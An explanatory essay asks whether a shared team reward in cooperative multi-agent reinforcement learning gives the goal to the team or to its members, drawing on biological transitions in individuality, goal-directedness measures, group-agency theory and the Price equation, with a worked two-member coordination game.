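# Does a common team reward give the goal to the team or to its members?

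## Common rewards and evolutionary transitions in brief

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several learning programs act in one environment and all receive the same reward. Researchers use it for warehouse robots, teams in video games and other tasks that a single controller handles badly. People tend to say that such a team has a goal, and also that each of its members has one. Biologists can likewise describe an animal as a whole or as a group of cells. The cells' distant ancestors lived and reproduced alone, yet biologists usually treat the animal, not the cell, as the thing that has adaptations and competes with others of its kind. The question is whether a common reward makes a team of learners into a single agent with a goal, as evolution made those cells into an animal, or whether they remain separate learners with their own objectives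 that happen to receive the same reward.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learner observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The environment then changes, and the next step begins. The learner's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each action. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it tries actions, and an algorithm changes the policy to make actions that brought high reward more likely.

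The algorithm is designed to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the algorithms into two families. Value-based methods estimate the return that follows each action and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return.

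The simplest value-based learner faces the same choice repeatedly and has no need to plan ahead. It keeps an estimate Q(a) for each action and, after each reward r, applies the update Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)], where α is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and an estimate of 0, a reward of 10 raises the estimate to 1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Although r is called a "reward", the learner need not enjoy it. The update requires only a number, and a designer decides what produces that number.

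### One reward for several learners

The formal model of a team with a common reward is the identical-payoff stochastic game. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, a conference paper that dates from 2000, build it from these parts:

- a set of states of the environment, with a probability for each state to be the starting one;
- a set of members, each with its own actions, its own possible observations, and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state;
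- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state once all members have acted;
- a payoff function r, which assigns one number to each combination of a state and a joint action (the actions of all members taken together).

At each step, every member gets its own observation and picks its own action. The joint action moves the environment to a new state, and every member receives the same reward r. The value of the game is the expected discounted sum of these rewards, Σ γᵗE[r(t)], and it depends on every member's policy.

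A common reward is a reward that is identical for every member of a team at every step. The definition restricts nothing else, so members may see different parts of the world, have different actions available, and not know what the others will do next. Amato works with a closely related model, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, which he describes as a game with partial observations in which all agents have the same reward. This setting is still common, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses local observations and a shared team reward.

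The members' policies together form the joint policy. If each member chooses independently, given only its own observations, the joint policy is factored, meaning that the probability of a joint action is the product of the members' separate probabilities. Some joint behaviours are impossible under a factored policy, because two members that randomize separately cannot ensure that their random choices match.

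Suppose a hundred robots fetch orders in a warehouse. With individual rewards, the designer gives +1 only to the robot that completes an order. Two robots might then head for the same shelf, and a robot loses nothing by blocking another's aisle. With a common reward, all hundred get +1 whenever any of them completes an order. No robot then gains at another's expense, but an idle robot gets the same +1 as the one that fetched the order, and a robot cannot work out from the reward alone what its own action contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

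A common reward also does not determine how the members are trained. Amato distinguishes three arrangements. In centralized training and execution, each member's action can depend on what all of them observe. In the simplest version, one ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the whole joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of members, which limits the method. In decentralized training and execution, each member learns separately and can use any single-agent algorithm. In the third and most common arrangement, the algorithm uses shared information during training, such as the other members' policies or the true state, but each member must later act on its own observations. Some designers go further and use one set of network weights for several members (parameter sharing).

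### A game with two members

A small game is enough to compare these ideas on the same numbers. Two members each choose A or B at the same time, without communicating, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Member 2 chooses A | Member 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 chooses A** | 5 | 0 |
| **Member 1 chooses B** | 0 | 10 |

One number per box is enough, since the reward is common. With individual rewards each box would need two.

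B-B is the best outcome for both members, but each member's best choice depends on what the other does. Let q be the probability that member 2 chooses B. Member 1 then expects 10q from B and 5(1 − q) from A, so B is better only if q is above one third. If both members start by choosing at random, B earns 5 on average and A earns 2.5, so learning should move both towards B. If member 2 chooses B only one time in five, A earns 4 on average and B earns 2, so member 1 has reason to move to A.

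Once both members have settled on A, leaving it is hard. If each still explores by choosing B in 5% of rounds, they both choose B only about once in 400 rounds. A member earns 0.5 on average when it chooses B and 4.75 when it chooses A. The two can therefore get stuck at half the reward they could have, even though the reward creates no conflict between them.

The game also shows the limit on factored policies. Suppose a designer wanted the team to play A-A half of the time and B-B the other half. A single controller could do this by tossing one coin and would earn 7.5 on average. Two members who each tossed their own coin would mismatch in half of all rounds and earn 3.75 on average.

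Peshkin and colleagues study a related game from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. The first member alone decides whether the pair enters a safe branch, which pays 5 whatever they do next, or a risky one, which pays 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. As long as the second member chooses each action on the risky branch with a probability between 25% and 75%, the first member can do no better than take the safe 5. In their experiment, two policy-gradient learners typically drifted towards the safe branch at first, but in all ten runs they ended with payoffs close to 10. This was partly because the policy encoding kept every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the first member never completely stopped choosing the risky branch, and the second member always had some reason to commit to one action there.

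### From single cells to animals

In biology, an "evolutionary transition in individuality" is the evolution of a new kind of individual from groups of formerly independent ones. Genes came together in genomes, simple cells combined into the complex cells of animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies that reproduce as units. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry established these events as a distinct subject of study in 1995.

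The step from single cells to animals is the familiar case. Michod (2007), in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, dates the origin of many-celled animals and plants to between 600 million and a billion years ago, too far back for anyone to trace the stages directly. He turns instead to the volvocine green algae, whose living species look like a series of stages. *Chlamydomonas* is a single cell that swims with its flagella, then absorbs them and divides. *Gonium* is a sheet of 8 to 32 cells, all alike. *Volvox carteri* is a ball with about 2,000 small cells that swim and never divide, and at most 16 large ones that reproduce. Cells that have specialized so far cannot survive and reproduce alone, and this, on Michod's account, is what turns the group into an individual. (He also holds that fitness itself passes from the cells to the group,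 a stronger claim, which needs its own examination.)

A group of cells that stick together is not yet an animal, and most cooperative groups never become individuals. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require two conditions:

1. Mutual dependence. Entities that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit.
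2. A relative lack of conflict within the group, so that one can think of the larger unit as an individual that maximizes its own fitness, that is, its success in surviving and reproducing.

An animal's cells meet both conditions. A skin cell has no future outside the body. The cells all descend from one fertilized egg, so they are a clonal group, and a gene in a skin cell gets into the next generation through its copies in the eggs or sperm. West and colleagues report that obligate multicellularity, which a species cannot give up, evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after division. Slime moulds instead form their many-celled bodies from separate cells that crawl together in a harsh environment. These cells meet neither condition, since they can live alone for many generations and some of them cheat. Complete repression of competition, under which no member can gain by cheating,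 would remove conflict even without relatedness.

Negligible conflict and mutual dependence can each occur without the other. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but the breeding females can still reproduce without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but between 5% and 14% of individuals try to become queens, far more than a colony needs. West and colleagues count neither case as a completed transition.

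The word "relative" matters in the second condition because even a single organism can contain some conflict. Mutations produce conflict among the cells of a body, and in some plants genes outside the nucleus cause male sterility, to their own advantage. West and colleagues describe a group as one maximizing agent as a working tool, for cases where conflict is so small that its effects on the group can be ignored. They add that whether this description fits can vary between traits in the same species. A colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* behaves as a unit when it forages, but its queen and workers are in open conflict over the ratio of males to females. Whether a team of learners is one agent or many may also depend on the behaviour in question.

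### Reward for fitness, team for organism

The analogy treats reward as fitness, the member as a cell and the team as an organism. Members that share a common reward then look like cells in a body, none of which can do well at the expense of the rest. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how evolutionary transitions tie the success of the parts to that of the whole, and lists cooperative multi-agent learning among the attempts to solve problems with collectives whose incentives are aligned. It also finds these attempts brittle and poor at handling new situations, a description that does not fit most animals.

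Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) turn the first part of the analogy into a formula in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They give each learner an artificial genome and treat its payoff as its individual fitness. Each learner's reward is its own payoff plus the other learner's payoff multiplied by h, the share of genes they have in common. They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give up an amount c of its own payoff to give the other a benefit b. If h is 0, each learner gets only its own payoff, and refusing to help is always better. If h is 1, both receive the same sum, which is a common reward. For values of h between 0 and 1, helping is better when hb is greater than c, which matches Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for help between relatives to evolve. In a test with 64 learners, one for each possible genome of six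 two-variant genes, cooperation appeared roughly where the rule predicts, while with ordinary individual rewards every learner defected. This agreement is not very surprising, because Rosseau and colleagues built relatedness into the reward by hand, but the formula does place the common reward on a biological scale of relatedness, as the reward of learners with identical genomes.

The analogy is looser elsewhere. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that evolution acts on replicators, such as genes, while reinforcement learning acts on the agents that carry them. In ordinary training nothing reproduces; an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the same policies. Mutual dependence also has no obvious counterpart. Each member of the A/B game earns a reward only if the other matches its choice, but a designer could train either one with a new partner or on a different task.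 The comparison therefore rests mostly on the second condition, the lack of conflict.

Suppose training has gone well and both members choose B in every round. The goal of earning 10 could belong to each member separately, with each choosing B as a means to a high reward, given what the other does. It could belong to the team, in which case each choice of B contributes to something the pair does, much as one muscle cell contributes to a step. It could also belong to the training process, which changed the policies until the average reward rose, or to the designer, who wrote the 10 into the table and wanted B-B from the start. The observed behaviour fits all of these descriptions equally well, so choosing among them requires a criterion for having a goal, such as the one the philosopher Samir Okasha calls unity of purpose.

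It is easy to confuse whether the members' interests are aligned with whether the members remain distinct optimizers. Their interests are aligned if no outcome is better for one member and worse for another. An optimizer is a process that changes something so as to raise a measured quantity. A designer can train a single controller on the A/B game, with one estimate for each of the four joint actions, or two separate learners with two estimates each. The payoff table and whatever it implies about conflict are the same in both cases, but the number of learning processes appears to differ.

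## What it takes for a group to have a goal

A goal bearer is an entity that meets a stated criterion for having a goal. People use "the team's goal" to mean several different things, and a team can have a goal in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of "the team's goal"

Suppose the two members of the A/B game are robots in a storeroom. Choosing A means going to a small crate, and choosing B means going to a large one. Neither robot can lift a crate alone, so a mismatch earns nothing. A sensor pays both robots 5 when a small crate leaves the floor and 10 when a large one does. After training, the robots are stuck at A-A. Someone who talks about this team's goal could mean any of these:

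1. What the reward measures. This is the size of the crate that leaves the floor.
2. What the designer wants. This is probably undamaged goods at the door, and the sensor does not register whether the robots drop the crate a moment later.
3. What the behaviour looks like an attempt to maximize. An observer would predict the robots well by assuming that they are after small crates, and badly by assuming that they are after as much reward as possible.
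4. What the system represents internally. If each robot is a simple value-based learner, it stores only its estimates for A and B, about 4.75 and 0.5. Neither robot stores an estimate for the joint action B-B, so no part of the system represents the 10 that the pair is missing.

If the robots had settled on B-B, the reward and the behaviour would both point to large crates, but each robot would still store only two numbers about its own actions.

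A common reward, by definition, fixes only what the reward measures. In that sense the robots have the same goal from the first step, before they have learned anything. Claims about what they pursue or represent need evidence about the trained robots. (A member can also learn to pursue a proxy, something that merely went along with the reward during training.)

### Fast deer and fast herds

Even when behaviour serves the team, the benefit may be incidental. The biologist George C. Williams illustrated this in 1966 by contrasting a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. In a herd of fleet deer, each animal is fast because fast animals escape predators, and the herd is fast only as a by-product. A fleet herd would have features that evolved because they help the herd, for instance if some deer kept watch while the others ate. Williams called the second kind of feature a group adaptation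 and the first a fortuitous group benefit. The two differ in how they evolved, so someone observing the herd at a single time may not be able to tell them apart.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, describe a statistical way to tell the two apart. One explains each individual's fitness w by its own trait p and by the average trait P of its group:

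w = β₁p + β₂P + e

Here e is the part of survival that neither trait explains. If β₂ is zero, a deer's survival depends only on its own speed, and any advantage of fast herds comes from the speed of their individual members. Otherwise, deer of equal speed have different chances of survival depending on their herd.

This method can mislead when the robots receive a common reward. In a modified version of the example, the two robots work in separate rooms, where each can lift a crate alone. A small crate is now worth 2.5 and a large one 5, and both robots receive the total. They never interact, so this ought to be a clear case of fleet deer. But with p as the value of the crate a robot lifts and P as the pair's average, each robot's reward is always exactly 2P, so β₁ is zero and β₂ is 2. The result looks like a pure group effect, but it comes entirely from how the designer assigns the reward.

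It is also too easy to answer yes to the historical question. Training made each robot prefer large crates because that raised the team's total, so the preference exists "because it benefits the team". Yet each robot would have learned the same preference from a reward of its own. A more useful question is whether the value of one member's choice depends on the other's choice, as it does in the original A/B game but not in separate rooms.

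The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) sets out a related distinction by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd between the beneficiary of selection, which is whatever gains from it in the long run, and the manifestor of adaptation, which is the entity that has the adaptations. On Richard Dawkins's view, for example, genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of a deer's fast running, but the deer has the legs adapted for it. A common reward makes all members beneficiaries of good play, but it does not follow that the team has adaptations.

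The word "adaptation" is ambiguous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In a weaker sense, selection only changes the proportions of existing traits, as it did with colour when dark peppered moths became common. In a stronger sense, changes accumulate and produce something beyond anything in the ancestral population, as with the beaks of Darwin's finches. A pair that moves from random choices to B-B is much more like the moths, since B was available from the start. A team that gradually developed a division of labour, as *Volvox* did with its swimming and reproducing cells, would be a better candidate for the stronger sense.

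### Unity of purpose

Okasha set out his own account of biological agency in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to a review by the philosopher Robert Wilson, the account rests on a distinction between two ways of thinking about agents. In type 1, the agent is an evolved entity. For example, a cactus has the goal of surviving, and its spines are a means to that end. In type 2, the agent is natural selection itself, as when people say that nature selects the best design. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified and type 2 tends to cause confusion.

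Type 1 thinking requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose. An entity has it if its different traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, which for an organism is its fitness. Genes that spread at the organism's expense break this unity, as do selfish members of a group. Okasha therefore accepts groups as agents only when they resemble a superorganism, a colony so integrated that it functions like one organism. The *Melipona* bees do not qualify because too many of them try to become queens.

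Wilson objects that the condition is either too strict or too weak. If every trait must serve the one goal, hardly any organism meets the condition, since most contain some genetic conflict. If some disunity is acceptable, as it surely is in human beings, we can no longer use the condition to decide when to treat the genes, rather than the organism, as agents. He suggests that one could just as well describe a plant with male-sterility genes as an agent that tolerates them.

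A pair trained on the A/B game easily passes the test for unity of purpose, because one reward shaped both policies and neither member can gain at the other's expense. But each member also passes on its own, since everything in its policy is there because it raised the reward that member received. The test can rule out a team whose members are in conflict, but it gives no reason to attribute the goal to a harmonious team rather than to its members.

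Type 2 thinking is easier to justify in machine learning than in biology, because a programmer wrote the training algorithm to raise a number, whereas nobody wrote natural selection to maximize anything. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines such thinking broadly enough to cover both types, as modeling an entity or a process as making a choice in order to achieve a goal. He also recounts a dispute about its dangers. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, warned that it is something of a trap, and Daniel Dennett replied that he had found no examples of anyone falling into it. The stuck robots provide a small example. No part of the system ever compared A-A with B-B, yet it is tempting to say that the team settled for the small crate, as if it had weighed the two.

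Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks that Okasha asks the wrong kind of question. Population biologists find it convenient to treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, and nobody minds that this is literally false. He considers an agent with a goal a similar device. To speak of an optimal trait, a biologist has to specify an agent and a goal for which the trait would be optimal. The biologist can then derive and test predictions, even if the trait is not at its optimum. The choice of agent is justified by how well the predictions turn out.

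Gardner applies this to clonal groups. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can be described as maximizing its own inclusive fitness, which counts its effects on relatives, or as one part of the whole body's response to infection. Okasha would call a trait with no social aspect an individual adaptation even in a clonal group. Gardner replies that the same trait is best for both the individual and the group here, so both descriptions lead to the same predictions and both are valid.

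Once a pair of robots has settled on B-B, we would predict that both will keep choosing B whether we ascribe the goal of a high reward to the team or to each member. The predictions differ for a pair stuck at A-A. A team with that goal should leave A-A, because it could get 10 instead of 5, but a member with the same goal should stay as long as its partner nearly always chooses A. The robots stay, so Gardner's standard, which makes the two levels equivalent in clonal groups, favours ascribing the goal to the members here, and a common reward does not guarantee that the team's optimum and the members' optima coincide.

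### Would it act differently if its actions had different consequences?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that requires experiments, not just observation. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

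The main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and decides to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes right. The experimenter then lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, lets the mouse learn about the change, and checks whether it goes left instead. If it does, its decision responds to the consequences.

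A second step separates ends from means. The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is. But the mouse stops responding to the ice if the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where it ends up, so its position was only a means and the cheese was the end. The same check applies to a robot in the A/B game. The robot responds to changes in its partner's policy only while the reward depends on whether the two match, so matching is a means to the reward.

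Whether a trained system counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that made it. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, while the thermostat alone is not. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not a policy that no longer learns.

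Once training has stopped, therefore, neither the A/B pair nor its members pass. If the designer swaps the 5 and the 10, the two frozen policies still choose B. With training included, each member passes. If member 2 always chooses B, and the designer changes the table so that the reward is 10 when member 1 chooses A and 0 when it chooses B, member 1 learns to choose A. The pair also passes if the designer swaps the 5 and the 10 and trains both members from scratch, because they start with random choices and now both move towards A.

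The result for the pair is less favourable if training continues from where it left off. Suppose the reward for B-B was at first only 1, and both members learned A. The designer then raises it to 50. With 5% exploration, B earns a member 2.5 on average and A still earns 4.75, so neither switches. The reward for B-B would have to exceed 95 before a member had reason to switch. Up to that point, the pair does not respond to a large increase in the reward it could earn, although each member still responds correctly to its partner.

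The method also gives a count of agents, but the count depends on how one draws the system. Kenton and colleagues assign decisions to the same agent if the same utility variable connects them. In one of their examples, a learner makes two decisions in a row that a human may override, and both belong to one agent because they aim at the same utility. A diagram of the A/B game with a single variable for the common reward would therefore contain one agent with two decisions. But one can also draw a separate variable for each member's copy of the reward, and this diagram contains two agents. An engineer can check that the copies are separate by altering only the one that goes to member 1. As long as each member's partner keeps the same policy, only member 1 will adapt.

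A diagram that shows a team as one agent and a diagram that shows its members as separate agents can both be accurate. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learner with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their reward. They find it accurate to describe these as two agents with different utilities, and also accurate, though less detailed, to describe the whole as one agent. A common reward makes it easy to draw a team as one agent, but that gives little reason to think it is a mistake to draw the members separately.

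### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. They also object that the causal test's answer can depend on which variables the modeller labels as "mechanisms", even if the underlying system is the same.

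The measure needs a prediction of how something with a given goal would behave, without assuming that it is good at reaching it. For each level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This gives a set M of predictions, from hopeless to perfect. The score of an actual policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in M of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

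The sum runs over all decisions D. Pa_D is what the decision-maker observes before the decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the prediction π* fits the choice, and the second measures how well random guessing would have done. E_π averages over the actual behaviour, and the measure uses the best prediction in the set.

For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 on average and blind guessing scores −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the prediction is perfect and the MEG is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for one decision between two options. For several decisions, the maxima add up.

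For a pair that always plays B-B, with the common reward as utility, the scores are:

- 0.69 for each member, if one treats its partner as part of the environment. B is the only best choice and the member always makes it.
- 1.39 for the pair, which is the maximum for two decisions.

The pair's score is higher only because it makes twice as many decisions. The two robots in separate rooms, which do not interact, would also score 1.39 together if the utility is the sum of their crates. A high score for a collection of learners therefore does not mean that they form one agent.

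In the stuck pair, each member again scores 0.69, because A is the only best reply to a partner who always chooses A, but the pair scores only about 0.31 out of 1.39. A pair can also earn 5 on average by playing much more randomly, with each member independently choosing B two thirds of the time. They then play B-B in four ninths of all rounds and A-A in one ninth, which averages 5. So the set of predictions does not contain "always A-A". The closest prediction has each member choose A about 58% of the time, and it earns slightly less than random play. A pair can score above zero on this measure by reliably doing badly as well as by doing well. The common reward therefore predicts each robot's behavior perfectly but predicts the pair's behavior poorly.

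The pair's score rises if it is measured against a different goal. For a utility function that values a payoff of exactly 5 above everything else, A-A is the only best outcome, and the pair scores the full 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world with a cliff, where they measured policies that were optimal for goal areas of different sizes. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal described this better than the official reward did.

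This flexibility is also a weakness. With enough freedom in the choice of utility function, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the result depends heavily on which variables one measures, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations. They think methods that look inside a system could do better, but consider them immature. The stuck robots are easy to look inside, and doing so reveals no preference for a payoff of 5 over one of 10.

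### Groups with judgements of their own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states specifying how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. Simple machines can qualify, such as a robot that finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright. A group qualifies only if the group itself has such states and keeps them reasonably consistent.

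It is harder than it sounds for a group to have a goal. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. They agree that he is liable if and only if a contract forbade a certain act and he did it.

| | Contract forbade it | Defendant did it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

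Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it lets each member hold any consistent views, gives every member the same weight, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

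To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these requirements. The court could vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he is not. List and Pettit take this as a reason to ascribe the judgement to the court itself, as a group agent whose attitudes do not just restate those of its members. The court's judgement still depends on the judges' views taken together, but the majority view on liability does not determine it.

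Two separate learners in the A/B game, by contrast, have no procedure that forms a judgement for the pair. When both are stuck at A-A, no state of the system corresponds to the belief that B-B gives a higher reward. Each learner does have its own two estimates and picks the action with the higher one, which may be enough to make it an agent in the same modest way as the cylinder robot.

Other training arrangements come closer to List and Pettit's standard. A single controller with one estimate for each joint action stores 5, 0, 0 and 10 and compares them. If the designer uses shared information in training and separate policies afterwards, the pair may have such a table during training and lose it when the members start to act on their own. The pair could then meet more of the standard during training than afterwards.

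### Passing at both levels

For two separate learners with simple value estimates, the results are as follows.

| Criterion | Each member | The pair at B-B | The pair at A-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity of purpose | yes | yes | yes |
| Causal test, policies frozen | no | no | no |
| Causal test, training included | yes | yes, if trained from scratch | no, if training continues from A-A |
| MEG for the common reward | 0.69 of 0.69 | 1.39 of 1.39 | about 0.31 of 1.39 |
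| List and Pettit's standard | perhaps, minimally | no | no |

When things go well, a team and its members can both satisfy unity of purpose, the causal test with training included, and the predictive measure. A successful team does behave like one agent, but this is not evidence that its members lack the goal. To say that the goal belongs to the team rather than to its members, one has to find something that is true of one and not the other.

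The stuck pair shows what such evidence could look like. The members' separate responses to each other keep both at A, so they would not explain why a pair reliably got out of A-A together. The explanation would have to involve something that compares joint actions, such as a single controller, a shared table of estimates, or members that each work out what the two of them should do (team reasoning).

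## Equal payoffs and the alignment of fitness within a group

Two robots stuck at A-A have no conflict of interest, yet they earn half of what they could, so a lack of conflict is not enough to make a group behave as if it were maximizing something. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen proposed a mathematical test for whether a group maximizes its own fitness. A group passes if natural selection changes gene frequencies as we would expect if every group were trying to have as many offspring as possible. Equal payoffs for all members satisfy most of this test but not all of it, as the A/B game shows.

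### Selection between groups and within groups

The test rests on an equation that George Price published in 1970. Each individual has a score p for some heritable trait. In the simplest case, p is 1 if the individual carries a certain gene and 0 if it does not. Let w be its expected number of surviving offspring, scaled so that the population average is 1. If offspring inherit their parent's score, the average score in the next generation is the average of w times p. The expected change is therefore

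Δp̄ = average(wp) − average(w) × average(p) = cov(w, p)

This covariance is positive if carriers of the gene have more offspring than average, and negative if they have fewer.

Now suppose that the population lives in groups of equal size. Write wᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ for member j of group i, and wᵢ and pᵢ for the averages of that group. An individual can differ from the population average because its group does, or because it differs from the rest of its group:

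wᵢⱼ − 1 = (wᵢ − 1) + (wᵢⱼ − wᵢ)

pᵢⱼ − p̄ = (pᵢ − p̄) + (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

To get the covariance, one multiplies the two right-hand sides and averages over all individuals. The products that mix a group difference with a member difference cancel out, because the members' differences from their own group's average add up to zero. This leaves

Δp̄ = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) across groups + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ) within each group

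These two terms, between-group selection and within-group selection, can have opposite signs. Suppose a population consists of two pairs. In one, two helpers expect 1.2 offspring each. In the other, a helper expects 0.2 and a cheat, who takes help and gives none, expects 1.4. Helpers make up 75% of this generation and 65% of the next. Between-group selection adds 5 percentage points to their share because the pair of helpers does better than the mixed pair, but within-group selection subtracts 15 because the cheat does much better than its partner.

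A covariance is zero if either quantity does not vary, so the within-group term can be eliminated in two ways. In a clonal group, all members have the same genes, so pᵢⱼ = pᵢ. Under repression of competition, members can have different genes but have the same expected reproductive success, so wᵢⱼ = wᵢ. If each member of the mixed pair had 0.8 expected offspring, the share of helpers would rise from 75% to 80%, entirely because pairs with more helpers have more offspring.

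Clonality and repression of competition have the same effect on the equation, but for different reasons. Gardner and Grafen explain that members of a clonal group share an ultimate objective, since each benefits from the success of the genes they all carry. Under repression, the members' ultimate objectives can differ, but each can advance its own only by helping the group.

### How competition stops

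Frank (2003) recounts in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that biologists first understood repression of competition in the formation of eggs and sperm. An animal has two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and normally both have an equal chance of getting into any egg or sperm. A gene therefore cannot gain at the expense of its counterpart, so it spreads only if the whole animal has more offspring. A few chromosomes do get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, often carrying harmful genes, and selection then favours genes elsewhere in the animal that suppress this advantage.

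Frank models how such fairness could evolve in a group whose members can police one another. The fitness of a member is

w = (1 − ca − dz) × [ā + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

Here z is how hard the member competes for resources, a is how much it polices the others, d and c are the losses from doing so, and a bar marks a group average. The first factor is what the member has left after these losses. The second is its share of the resources: a fraction ā is split equally among everyone, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the success of the group, which unpoliced competition reduces. With complete policing (ā = 1), the last two factors both equal 1 and a member gains nothing by competing harder.

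In Frank's model, if there is no policing and competing costs nothing, competition settles at 1 − r and average fitness at r, where r is a member's average relatedness to its group, itself included. Policing then spreads if r < 1 − c, where c is the cost of policing. If c is 0.5, policing spreads in a group with relatedness 0.25, where competition has cut fitness to a quarter of its maximum. It does not spread in a group with relatedness 0.75, because close relatives already compete less. Policing and relatedness are therefore largely substitutes in this model.

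The fraction ā plays much the same role as the common part of a team's reward, which a designer can simply set to 1. Equal payoffs make competition useless, but Frank's model shows that repressing competition does not necessarily make members less competitive. If competing does not directly reduce a member's own fitness, members under strong policing can evolve to compete harder than before, because competition then does little damage. The same behaviour would ruin the group if policing stopped, and Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish that explodes when brought to the surface.

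Policing does not have to serve the group, either. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers find and remove these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2n), where n is the effective number of males the queen has mated with, so it is 0.3 if n is 10. If n is greater than two, a worker does better by replacing her sisters' sons with the queen's. Gardner and Grafen conclude that policing causes group adaptation but cannot itself be a group adaptation, because there is no group-level maximizer until policing is in place. Similarly, the designer imposes a common reward from outside, so the designer, rather than the team, prevents members from gaining at one another's expense.

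### Common rewards and shared weights

A common reward resembles repression of competition. If we treat reward as fitness, wᵢⱼ = wᵢ holds by construction. This is stricter than Gardner and Grafen's condition, which requires only that members have equal success on average. Their condition allows a colony in which most individuals end up sterile, as long as each started with the same chance of reproducing.

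Price's equation describes a population of groups that leave different numbers of offspring, whereas ordinary training usually has a single team. The equation can show how equal payoffs affect members' incentives, but a learning algorithm may not respond to those incentives as natural selection does.

Parameter sharing is closer to clonality, because a change in the shared weights changes every member's policy. Members with identical weights can still behave differently. Rosseau and colleagues suggest running many learners on one network that receives an identifier for each learner, so that it can learn a different policy for each. This alone does not invalidate the comparison with clonality, since nerve and muscle cells also behave differently despite having the same genes.

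A more serious difference is that parameter sharing copies what the members have learned but does not ensure that they try new things together. When one member tries B at random, its partner is probably choosing A, so the shared estimate for B stays low. In a clonal pair, by contrast, a mutation inherited from the founder affects both members at once.

### The group as a maximizing agent

Gardner and Grafen express the idea of a goal as an optimization program, a device from economics and control theory. It consists of a strategy, a set of all possible strategies, and an objective function that gives a number for each. In their "group as maximizing agent" analogy, the agent is the group, and its strategy is the group's phenotype, that is, its observable traits and behaviour. The objective function W is the group's expected reproductive success:

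maximize W(π) over all possible group phenotypes π

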